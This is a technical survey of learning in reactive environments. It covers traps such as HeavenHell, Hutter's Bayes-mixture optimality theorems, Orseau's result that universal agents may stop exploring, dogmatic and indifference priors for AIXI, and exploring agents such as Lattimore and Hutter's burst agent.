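An agent with too many actions to try learns slowly. If each error loses the agent only one cycle's reward, a long enough lifetime makes up for the delay. But some errors also change which rewards the agent can reach afterwards. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify such traps as the main difficulty for agents that learn by acting, at least when the class of possible environments is countable.

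### Two unmarked doors

Hutter's HeavenHell is about the simplest possible example of a trap. It has two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_i$, every reward is 1 if the first action was $i$ and 0 otherwise. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes this as a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back.

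A policy that starts with action 0 earns $m$ in $\mu_0$ and nothing in $\mu_1$. Starting with action 1 reverses these results. Randomising doesn't help, because a policy that chooses action 0 first with probability $p$ has regret $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_0$ and $pm$ in $\mu_1$. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. In that environment, the average regret per cycle is at least 1/2, whatever the lifetime. So no policy is self-optimising in both environments.

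In HeavenHell, the loss grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime, unlike in OnlyOne, where a single action earns a reward and the failed tries become a negligible part of a long enough life.

A smaller interface can't help either, because an agent needs at least two actions to have a choice. The rules are already simple, since a few bits describe each environment. The agent also learns as fast as possible, because after one reward it knows which environment it is in and can predict all later rewards correctly. But it can no longer use this knowledge. Legg points out that sequence prediction avoids the problem because a wrong prediction affects only its own cycle.

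Legg doesn't regard HeavenHell as a design flaw in AIXI. The informed agent for $\mu_0$ would also go to hell in $\mu_1$, and no agent can succeed in both without advance information. He concludes that optimality theorems should concern classes of environments in which a single agent can learn to do well.

### If any policy can succeed, the Bayesian agent can

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved a theorem about all such classes. It has four conditions:

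- The class $\mathcal{M}$ is finite or countable and contains the true environment $\mu$.
- Every environment $\nu$ in the class has a positive weight $w(\nu)$.
- Rewards lie between 0 and some fixed maximum.
- For each lifetime $m$ there is a policy $p_m$, the same for the whole class, and its average shortfall goes to zero in every environment as $m$ grows.

Under these conditions, the average shortfall of the Bayesian agent for $\mathcal{M}$ also goes to zero in every environment. The last condition is obviously necessary, and the theorem shows it is also sufficient. The environments don't need to have states, forget the past or resemble one another.

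The proof compares weighted sums of regrets. Let $\Delta_\nu(\pi)=V^*_\nu-V^\pi_\nu$ be the regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the single environments. The Bayesian agent $\pi_\xi$ maximises this average, so it minimises the weighted sum of the regrets. Hence

$$w(\mu)\,\Delta_\mu(\pi_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(\pi_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(p_m).$$

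The first inequality holds because regret is never negative. Dividing by $w(\mu)\,m$ bounds the Bayesian agent's average shortfall in $\mu$. We still need to show that the weighted average of the shortfalls of $p_m$ goes to zero. This is immediate for a finite class. In an infinite class, the shortfalls may shrink far more slowly in some environments than in others, so Hutter splits the class into two parts. The first part contains finitely many environments that carry all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, and for long enough lifetimes all their shortfalls are below $\varepsilon$. The remaining environments contribute at most $\varepsilon$ times the maximum reward.

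Suppose that HeavenHell had a third action, looking, which earns nothing but reveals which door leads to heaven. A policy that looks first and then takes that door has a regret of only 1 in both environments, so the theorem applies. If the two environments have weights 2/3 and 1/3, the expected total reward is $\tfrac23m$ for guessing and $m-1$ for looking first. The Bayesian agent therefore looks first if its lifetime is longer than three cycles. A class can thus contain traps and still allow a self-optimising policy, provided the agent can learn about the traps before it has to make an irreversible choice.

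The same example shows how the guarantee can become vacuous. If $p_m$ has a regret of at most 1 throughout the class, the proof bounds the Bayesian agent's regret by $1/w(\mu)$. Suppose the agent gives a weight of $2^{-40}$ to the environment in which its preferred door leads to hell. Over $2^{32}$ cycles, it expects to lose $2^{-8}$ rewards by guessing and 1 by looking, so it guesses. If the unlikely environment is the true one, the agent loses everything. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent that lives for more than $2^{40}$ cycles, about 35,000 years at one cycle a second, would look.

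The theorem also gives no guarantee for AIXI. Each class has its own Bayesian agent, and AIXI's class contains all computable environments, including HeavenHell, so no policy is self-optimising in the whole class, as the theorem requires. An agent whose mixture contains only bandits is self-optimising in every one of them, but AIXI in one of those bandits may avoid a harmless action because it wrongly believes the action leads to a trap.

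Hutter himself pointed out another weakness. The Bayesian agent's policy depends on its lifetime, so the theorem describes a series of agents with longer and longer lives, not one agent as it ages. He therefore proved a second version for a single immortal agent that discounts its rewards. This agent's weight for $\mu$ changes with experience, and the bound would fail if the weight sank towards zero. Hutter rules this out by showing that the ratio of the history's probability under $\xi$ to its probability under $\mu$ converges to a finite number with probability one, because the ratio's expected next value never exceeds its present value.

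Like asymptotic optimality, the second version compares the agent with the best policy from the same history. It therefore applies to environments with traps only because it does not count the reward lost by falling into them.

### Classes that forgive mistakes

Hutter's list of classes with self-optimising policies includes bandits, classification tasks, repeated games, prediction problems and ergodic Markov decision processes. In an ergodic process, some policy visits every state again and again. Legg explains that this matters for learning because the right actions can overcome any long-term effect of the current state, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

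For ergodic processes, Hutter sketches a simple policy in which the agent acts at random for $k_0$ cycles, estimates the transition probabilities from its observations, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. The random phase reduces the total reward by at most a fraction $k_0/m$, and errors in the estimates reduce the reward per cycle by an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt{k_0}$. With $k_0=m^{2/3}$, both losses are on the order of $m^{-1/3}$. For a lifetime of $m=2^{32}$ cycles at one cycle a second, the random phase lasts about a month, and $m^{-1/3}$ is 0.06%.

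However, the constant in front of this rate can be enormous, because the proof has to allow for states that random actions seldom reach. With ten states, two actions and a probability of at least 1/2 for every possible transition, the proof guarantees only about 0.25 observations of any given transition, on average, during that month. For example, an agent facing a combination lock that resets after each wrong digit can undo every mistake, but random presses rarely open the lock.

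Legg shows that several familiar classes of environment are ergodic processes or reduce to them. His definition of ergodic is slightly stricter than Hutter's, since it also requires a policy under which states don't recur only at fixed intervals. In a bandit, an agent that picks each arm with equal probability can receive any possible percept in any cycle. In a classification task, the next object doesn't depend on the agent's earlier answers, so a wrong label affects only one reward. In a repeated game, a mistake may lose the agent the current game, but another follows.

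Repeated games don't quite fit the definition, because the opening position recurs only at fixed intervals. Legg therefore treats each whole game as one cycle and the agent's list of moves as one action, which turns the repeated game into a bandit. But a fixed list of moves can't respond to the opponent. The argument works if each action is instead a complete strategy for one game. The class still qualifies because there are finitely many strategies, but there are too many for the reduction to be of much practical use. A game of ten rounds with two possible moves and two possible replies in each has $2^{1023}$ strategies.

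Known lower bounds on worst-case regret are higher when mistakes take longer to undo. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), cites bounds of order $\sqrt{km}$ for bandits with $k$ arms and $\sqrt{|S||A|\,d\,m}$ for Markov decision processes with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where $m$ is the number of cycles in the agent's life. The diameter $d$ is the average number of cycles that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. For a bandit with two arms and a life of $2^{32}$ cycles, $\sqrt{km}$ is about 93,000. In HeavenHell the diameter is infinite, and the regret over the same life can be all 4.3 billion rewards.

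Ryabko and Hutter argue that an agent doesn't need to return to earlier states as long as it can regain high rewards. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward, defined as the upper limit of the average. For any countable class of such environments, there is a single policy that, in each of them, comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often.

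The agent's average reward may not stay near its maximum, because recovery can take too long. Suppose a wrong press in cycle $k$ makes the agent lose the next $k$ rewards. The agent can always recover, but a single exploratory press in cycle one million reduces its average at cycle two million to 1/2. If it has to keep exploring at longer and longer intervals, its average can approach 1 between exploratory presses and then fall to about 1/2 after each one.

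Ryabko and Hutter exclude irreversible mistakes by requiring environments to be value-stable. This means that an agent that learns which environment it is in after any $k$ actions can still catch up with one that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. They prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy, a result that also appears in the earlier *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*. Their policy acts on one hypothesis about the environment and periodically tests another that predicts a higher achievable average reward. It discards whichever hypothesis the results contradict. All ergodic Markov decision processes are value-stable, and so are some environments that no finite set of states can describe.

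For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter consider a more modest target, which is the best average reward an agent can still get after the worst possible history. In HeavenHell this target is 0, so every policy reaches it.

### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

Even an agent in hell can count as asymptotically optimal. Leike's thesis gives conditions under which asymptotic optimality also implies low regret. The main one is a different version of recoverability:

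$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*_\mu$ is the best policy for $\mu$. The formula compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that acts as badly as possible until cycle $t$ and then switches to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their values at cycle $t$ goes to 0 as $t$ grows, but in HeavenHell it is always 1.

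If $\mu$ is recoverable and an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its regret grows more slowly than $m$, provided the discounting meets three conditions:

- Every cycle has a positive weight.
- The weights never increase from one cycle to the next.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age $t$.

The proof first combines the two assumptions about the agent and the environment. By asymptotic optimality, the agent eventually does nearly as well as anyone could from its own history. By recoverability, its history is then nearly as good a starting point as any other. So from some cycle $t_0$ onwards, no rival's expected discounted future is better by more than $\varepsilon$. A lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted rewards, which simplifies to

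$$R_m\;\le\;t_0+\varepsilon m+H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at cycle $m$, the number of cycles that carry all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. The agent may have lost all reward before $t_0$, and it may lose a little in each later cycle. The last term is needed because the agent may give up rewards shortly before cycle $m$ in return for larger ones after it. The bound divided by $m$ approaches $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small.

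Suppose the weight of cycle $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, $\varepsilon$ is 1%, $t_0$ is $2^{24}$ and $m$ is $2^{32}$. The effective horizon at the end is then about 604,000 cycles, or a week at one cycle a second, and the regret is at most 1.4% of the lifetime. But the theorem gives no upper limit on $t_0$, and if $t_0$ exceeds $m$, the bound guarantees nothing.

The conditions on discounting prevent the agent from neglecting rewards that count towards regret. If discounting gave some cycles no weight, or much less weight than later ones, the agent might sacrifice the rewards in those cycles. If the horizon grew in proportion to its age, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

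Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 per cycle except in a pit that takes the agent ten cycles to climb out of. With $\gamma=0.99$, falling into the pit reduces the best attainable value from 1 to 0.90. The reduction is the same at every age, so the environment isn't recoverable, although the pit does little harm. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, a fall at cycle $2^{24}$ reduces the value by only 0.12%, and later falls reduce it by less. In general, if the effective horizon grows without limit, an environment with finitely many states is recoverable as long as the agent can always get back to the states that matter. The theorem is therefore most useful when the horizon grows without limit, but more slowly than the agent's age.

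Leike and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows $\mu$ can have high regret in an unrecoverable environment, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose the agent must first choose between a reward of 1 per cycle for 100 cycles, followed by nothing, and a reward of 1/2 per cycle forever. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values are 0.63 and 0.5, so the agent takes the first option. Its regret after $m$ cycles is $m/2-100$.

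### Counting a fatal choice as one error

In 2003, Hutter proposed counting the cycles in which AIXI and the informed agent would act differently, which changes the score instead of restricting the environments. Let $D_n$ be the expected number of differences in the first $n$ cycles. Hutter says that AIXI can asymptotically learn $\mu$ if $D_n/n\to0$. If the agent makes the wrong first choice in HeavenHell, that choice is the only difference, so $D_n/n=1/n$ and the agent meets this condition.

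The argument for this count is that no agent could have known which door to open. In HeavenHell, every deterministic policy has a regret of $m$ in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst-case regret is the same for good and bad learners. Legg describes a related game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who has learned the pattern says yes and dies, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed it may say no and survive. Legg concludes that a test of intelligence should reward actions that were likely to succeed given what the agent knew.

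This defence fails when the agent could have found out which environment it was in. In the variant where the agent can look first, the informed agent goes straight to heaven, so an agent that looks differs from it once and has a count of 1 in both environments. An agent that guesses has a count of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. By this measure guessing is never worse than looking and sometimes better, although it risks $m$ rewards to save one. Leike and colleagues make the same criticism of asymptotic optimality, that it gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

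Rare errors can also add up to a large loss. Suppose the agent faces two unmarked doors in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each wrong choice halves all rewards from then on. An agent that always chooses wrongly makes only 33 errors in $2^{32}$ cycles, so $D_n/n$ is close to zero. Yet its total reward is about 16, while the informed agent's is about 4.3 billion.

Hutter suggested weighting each error by the value lost, so that a choice between two nearly equal actions would hardly count. He left the details open because they didn't affect his qualitative argument, but they determine the result in HeavenHell. The wrong first choice there loses a value of $m$, so the weighted count is $m$, the same as the regret. Dividing the lost value by the number of remaining cycles brings the count back to 1, but only because it ignores how long the loss lasts.

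## Why a Bayesian agent may stop exploring

In HeavenHell, no agent could have known which door to choose. But a Bayesian agent can also do badly forever in an environment without traps, where trying another action once would have corrected its mistake. This can happen because the predictions of the mixture $\xi$ need not become accurate for actions the agent never takes, a gap that Hutter acknowledged in 2000.

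### Correct predictions and the wrong button

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons in each cycle, and the left button gives a reward of 1/2. In the good environment, the right button always gives a reward of 1. In the bad environment, pressing the right button once permanently ends rewards from both buttons. If the program for the bad environment is one bit shorter, the bad environment has weight 2/3 and the good one has weight 1/3.

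With $m$ cycles remaining, the agent expects a total reward of $m/3$ from pressing right and $m/2$ from always pressing left, so it presses left and receives 1/2. Both environments give this reward for pressing left, so the weights don't change, and the agent makes the same choice in the next cycle. If the good environment is the true one, the agent correctly predicts every percept of its life with certainty, yet loses about 2.1 billion in total reward over $2^{32}$ cycles.

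The agent fails even the more lenient definitions of optimality, which an agent can still meet after a wrong choice in HeavenHell. It could start pressing right at any age and earn 1 per cycle, so the gap between its value and the best attainable value never closes. Hutter's count of differing actions grows by one in every cycle, because the informed agent always presses right.

The agent stays with left because it believes in a trap that doesn't exist. If right merely gave a reward of 0 in the bad environment, a failed try would lose only 1/2, and the agent would try right if it had a lifetime of more than two cycles. Even if the good environment had a weight of one in a million, a lifetime of a million cycles (12 days at one cycle per second) would be enough to justify trying right. Discounting removes this advantage of a long life. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent never tries right if the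 good environment has a weight below about 1%, because the discounted gain adds up to only about 100 cycles' worth.

What a Bayesian agent does learn is the value of its own policy. If a policy $\pi$ produces the history in $\mu$, then with probability one

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

This is stronger than the bound on errors in predicting the next percept, because value depends on the agent's whole discounted future. But both terms are values of the same policy. In the example, both equal 1/2 per cycle from the start, while the best policy earns 1 per cycle.

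The agent could use the data it lacks. Hutter's self-optimising theorem for immortal agents can also apply to a history produced by another policy. If that policy explores enough, the Bayesian agent's value from that point on approaches the best attainable. In the example, a supervisor could force the agent to press right once, which would settle the question permanently in the good environment but end all rewards in the bad one.

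### Orseau's theorem

Such failures also occur without unlucky weights. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, and he extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. No Bayesian agent whose class contains all computable environments is asymptotically optimal in that class, even in the weak sense.

The proof uses an environment $\mu$ in which left pays 1/2 and right starts a detour. During the detour every reward is 0, and afterwards the agent is back at its two buttons. If the agent presses right in cycle $t$, the detour lasts long enough to cover all but a share $1/t$ of the weight in its discounted future. With $\gamma=0.99$, a detour that starts in cycle $2^{24}$ lasts about 1,655 cycles, or 28 minutes at one cycle a second. The argument then runs as follows, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

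1. Suppose the agent presses right infinitely often in $\mu$. Its true value at each such press is at most $1/t$, which goes to 0.
2. The agent learns the value of its own policy, so its value under $\xi$ must also go to 0 at these presses.
3. However, $\mu$ is deterministic and fits the history, so its weight never falls below $w(\mu)$. Always pressing left earns 1/2 per cycle in $\mu$, so the best value under $\xi$ is at least $w(\mu)/2$.
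4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent must at some point return from its last detour.
5. Now take a second environment that is identical up to that point, but where right pays 1 in every later cycle. The agent has the same history there, so it keeps pressing left and never notices the change.

From then on, the agent's value is 1/2, while the best attainable value is 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually settles for what it has because exploring further no longer seems worthwhile.

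The length of the detour depends on the agent's horizon. If every detour lasted ten cycles while the horizon kept growing, the reward lost by taking one would become negligible and step 1 would fail. The horizon must also be computable for the environment to be computable, which explains the title of Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

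Like the positive theorems about limits, this one gives no useful time bound. The contradiction can arise only once $1/t < w(\mu)/2$. If the rules of $\mu$ take 100 bits, this happens around cycle $2^{101}$, far beyond a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles. The agent probably stops exploring much earlier, because the weight of $\mu$ grows as the agent rules out other environments, but the proof doesn't show when.

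Orseau's result holds for every universal prior, not only the bad ones that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions. A bad prior can also determine the agent's behaviour from the first cycle, which is worse.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter constructed such a prior, which they call dogmatic. They start with any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, every reward is 0 forever. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because it can approximate $\xi$ and compute $\pi$, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. The new mixture is

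$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It is still universal, since every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than one.)

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture, $\nu$ and $\xi$, make identical predictions, so their weights remain $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ whatever the agent perceives. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so the value of departing is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ has a value above $\varepsilon$ under the original mixture.

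With $\varepsilon=1/1000$, the agent is 99.9% certain that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell. If $\pi$ is "always press left" and pressing left gives a reward of 1/2, the agent never presses right, whatever the reward for doing so. It would try something else only if it expected so little reward from following $\pi$ that it had almost nothing to lose.

Dogmatic priors can make AIXI fail in classes that seem harmless:

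- **Bandits.** The agent can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward.
- **Markov decision processes.** It can get stuck in any loop of states that yields some reward.
- **Sequence prediction.** If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI earns 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

The last failure does not occur if the agent cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that the agent is then so hedonistic that no threat of hell deters it. This horizon is enough for prediction, where a guess has no later consequences, but it also removes any reason to explore for later rewards.

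A Bayesian agent whose environment class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. This is because exploring such a process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of cycles, which becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon as the horizon grows. If the horizon is bounded, this argument fails, and a dogmatic prior can again keep the agent on a poor policy.

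The dogmatic prior works with any discounting whose weights have a finite sum, but how completely the agent follows $\pi$ depends on its lifetime. If the lifetime is finite, there are only finitely many possible histories, and $\pi$ has a positive value under $\xi$ after each of them. So $\varepsilon$ can be small enough that the agent never departs from $\pi$, even if it receives no reward. Every policy is then AIXI's policy for some universal prior. For an immortal agent with discounting, it is enough to enforce $\pi$ until the remaining rewards hardly count. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.001, that takes about 690 cycles.

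An $\varepsilon$ of about $2^{-40}$, apart from a constant factor, is small enough to keep the agent obedient for all 136 years, so $\varepsilon$ needn't be absurdly small. For each cycle $k$, AIXI's class contains an environment that copies $\xi$ up to cycle $k$ and then gives reward 1 forever. No history of $k$ cycles can reduce this environment's weight relative to $\xi$, so after any such history $\pi$ has a value of at least about $2^{-K(k)}$, apart from a constant factor. For $k$ up to $2^{32}$, $K(k)$ is at most around 40 bits.

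### A prior that makes all actions equal

The indifference prior instead leaves AIXI with no preferences. Leike and Hutter obtain it by changing the universal computer. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. On the new computer, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one per cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the computer replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

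The universal mixture results from feeding the computer random bits, so each of these extra bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The effect is the same as tossing a coin in every cycle to decide whether to swap the buttons. The probability of each percept is then the same whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the extra input shifts the actions cyclically instead of swapping them.

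This construction needs a finite lifetime and a computer designed for that lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles, the swaps stop and its actions matter again, so the theorem no longer holds. The computer is also very unnatural. For a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles, even its shortest program takes more than half a gigabyte. Leike and Hutter note that such a computer also makes the guarantee for pure prediction useless, because an error bound proportional to $K(\mu)$ exceeds the number of predictions.

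### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

If AIXI's expected reward depends so heavily on its prior, it would be useful to define optimality without weighting environments by a prior. Pareto optimality uses no such weights, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Some environment replays the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action that $\pi$ would take, and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

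The proof works for both mortal and immortal agents, as long as some reward after the disagreement still counts, but it needs environments with traps. Pareto optimality excludes some policies in a class without traps that contains only two environments, R and L. In R, the right button always gives reward 1 and the left gives 0, and in L the rewards are swapped. Over two cycles, an agent that presses right and then left gets a total of 1 in both environments. An agent that presses right and switches only after a 0 gets 2 in R and 1 in L, so the first policy is not Pareto optimal.

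A stricter definition, balanced Pareto optimality, adds up gains and losses over all environments, using the weights of the prior. This amounts to having the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure is a policy's average value over all environments,

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi,$$

where all values start from the empty history. Because the score is simply the value under $\xi$, the AIXI that uses $\xi$ has the highest score by definition. Leike and Hutter proved that little remains of this advantage when the agent and the measure use different universal priors:

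- **A different agent.** For any measure $\Upsilon_\xi$, some AIXI with another universal prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. A computable policy can come close to the minimum by memorising the first actions of an agent that minimises reward, and a dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow that policy.
- **A different measure.** For any given AIXI and any $\varepsilon$, there is a measure on which this AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$ and the best policy at least $1-\varepsilon$. The measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's own first action leads to hell and every other first action to heaven.
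- **A different winner.** Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on some measure.

The first and third results depend on discounting or a finite lifetime, because one policy has to match another only until the remaining rewards are negligible. The second needs no such condition, because the first action already determines the outcome. Under the indifference prior, every policy with the matching finite lifetime gets the same, and therefore the highest, score.

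### How much the choice of prior explains

The objection that these priors are contrived is strong against the indifference prior, with its half-gigabyte programs, but weaker against the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter measured how many extra bits one universal computer needs to run the programs of another. A dogmatic computer with $\varepsilon=1/1000$ needs only 10 extra bits to run any ordinary program. To run the dogmatic computer's programs, an ordinary computer needs descriptions of itself, of $\pi$ and of $\varepsilon$, which can all be short.

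Ten extra bits hardly matter in pure prediction, but they can determine how an agent behaves for its whole life. Requiring short translations in both directions would therefore limit how small $\varepsilon$ can be in this construction, but it wouldn't exclude dogmatic computers. It also wouldn't settle which computer to measure from.

There is still an informal reason to expect better from an ordinary computer. An environment that punishes all departures from $\pi$ and one that rewards them with 1 forever both have a complexity of about $K(\pi)$ plus a constant. Their weights should therefore be similar, and the imagined punishments and rewards should roughly cancel. But a difference of a few bits could decide a choice about which the agent has no data, as one bit did in the example with the bad environment.

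AIXI's defenders can also reply that its behaviour is correct given its prior. An agent that believes pressing right is fatal with probability 2/3 should press left. Orseau made a similar point in 2013, describing AIXI's suboptimal behaviour as "still the most rational one". Genewein and colleagues still present AIXI as the upper bound of the universal intelligence measure. But with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal for some universal prior, so this defence is informative only if there is a reason to prefer one prior to the others. A reply in the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* accepts this consequence, saying that how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn "all depends on its prior".

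A natural universal computer would provide such a reason. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for one by considering how easily universal computers simulate one another. Each computer simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the program it needs to do so. A stationary distribution for these random moves would give every computer a natural weight, but Müller found that none exists. Leike and Hutter suggest that their results could guide further attempts, since a natural computer should at least not be dogmatic or indifferent.

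Even finding a natural prior would not restore asymptotic optimality, because Orseau's theorem applies to natural priors too. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces a Bayesian agent to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough. The agent then keeps its initial biases unless its designers give it a separate reason to explore.

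## Agents designed to keep exploring

AIXI explores only when exploring raises its expected reward under its own mixture, and Orseau's theorem shows that this is not enough exploration for asymptotic optimality. Several researchers have therefore given their agents a separate reason to explore. Such an agent must explore enough to discover every better option, but not so much that exploring keeps its value below the best attainable.

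### A lock that takes 29 presses to open

Lattimore and Hutter (*Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, 2011) studied this conflict with two environments. In the plain environment, pressing up gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing down gives 0. The locked environment is the same until some cycle $T$. After that, a long enough run of down presses opens a lock, and down then gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps pressing it.

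The lock opens only after an unbroken run of down presses, just long enough to cover a quarter of the weight in the agent's discounted future. With $\gamma=0.99$ that is 29 presses. An agent that presses down from now on earns nothing for 28 cycles and 1 in every later cycle, which has a value of 0.75, while pressing up has a value of 0.5. Separate presses of down never open the lock, however many the agent makes.

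The burst of exploration must therefore be about as long as the agent's effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.999$, the horizon is ten times longer and the run grows to 288 presses. The agent can ignore much longer locks. With $\gamma=0.99$, a lock that took 100 presses would have a value of only 0.37, too little to justify opening it.

The example can be used to prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose a policy is, and let it act in the plain environment. Each time it starts a run of 29 down presses, its value is at most 0.374, while the best value is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so there is a last such run. Let $T$ be a cycle after that run. In the locked environment with this $T$, the policy has the same history and never opens the lock. Its value stays at or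 below 0.5 while the best value is at least 0.75, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for every computable discount function.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, because a computable environment can compute the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action. They further showed that no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal if cycle $k$ has the weight $1/(k(k+1))$. At age $t$, half of the remaining weight then lies beyond cycle $2t$, so a useful burst of exploration has to last about as long as the agent has already lived. An agent aged 194 days would have to explore for another 194 days. Exploring this way repeatedly takes up a fixed share of the agent's life, but an agent that stops doing so misses the lock.

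### What random policies change

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, although their abstract states this for every agent. The proof depends on their definition of a policy as a function from histories to actions, which excludes random policies. The value of a random policy is an expectation over its future random choices, so a very unlikely run of down presses hardly reduces the value beforehand, even if such runs keep happening forever.

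A simple policy for the two environments shows the difference. In each cycle $t$ until the lock opens, the agent independently presses down with probability $t^{-1/29}$. In the plain environment this probability goes to zero, so the policy's value approaches 0.5, the best possible. The probability of 29 down presses in a row starting in cycle $t$ is about $1/t$. These probabilities sum to infinity, so in the locked environment the agent eventually opens the lock with probability one. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, which no deterministic policy can be for every $T$.

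It is also extremely slow. After $2^{32}$ cycles, the agent still presses down 47% of the time. The probability falls below 1% only after $10^{58}$ cycles.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that a random policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which is correct for deterministic policies. Strong optimality is a slightly weaker requirement for a random policy, though, because the agent may take wrong actions infinitely often, as long as each one was improbable just before it happened.

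Cohen and colleagues note that, with a simple change, the result that limits computable policies also covers random ones. For example, an environment with two actions can compute the policy's probabilities and reward an action whose probability is at most 0.51.

These are the main agents with proofs of asymptotic optimality in such large classes:

| Agent | Environments | Discounting | Optimality |
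|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent (2011) | All deterministic computable ones | Geometric | Weak |
| BayesExp (2013) | All computable ones | Horizon grows more slowly than age | Weak |
| Thompson sampling (2016) | Any countable class | Any weights with a finite sum | In mean |
| Inq (2019) | All computable ones | Bounded horizon | Strong |
| AIQI (2026) | Any class that meets a "grain of truth" condition | Geometric or faster | Strong, up to a tolerance ε |

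### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent starts from a list of all deterministic computable environments. In each cycle $t$ it does the following:

1. With probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ cycles.
2. During a burst, it chooses every action at random.
3. Otherwise, it finds the first environment on the list that fits its history and takes the best action for that environment.

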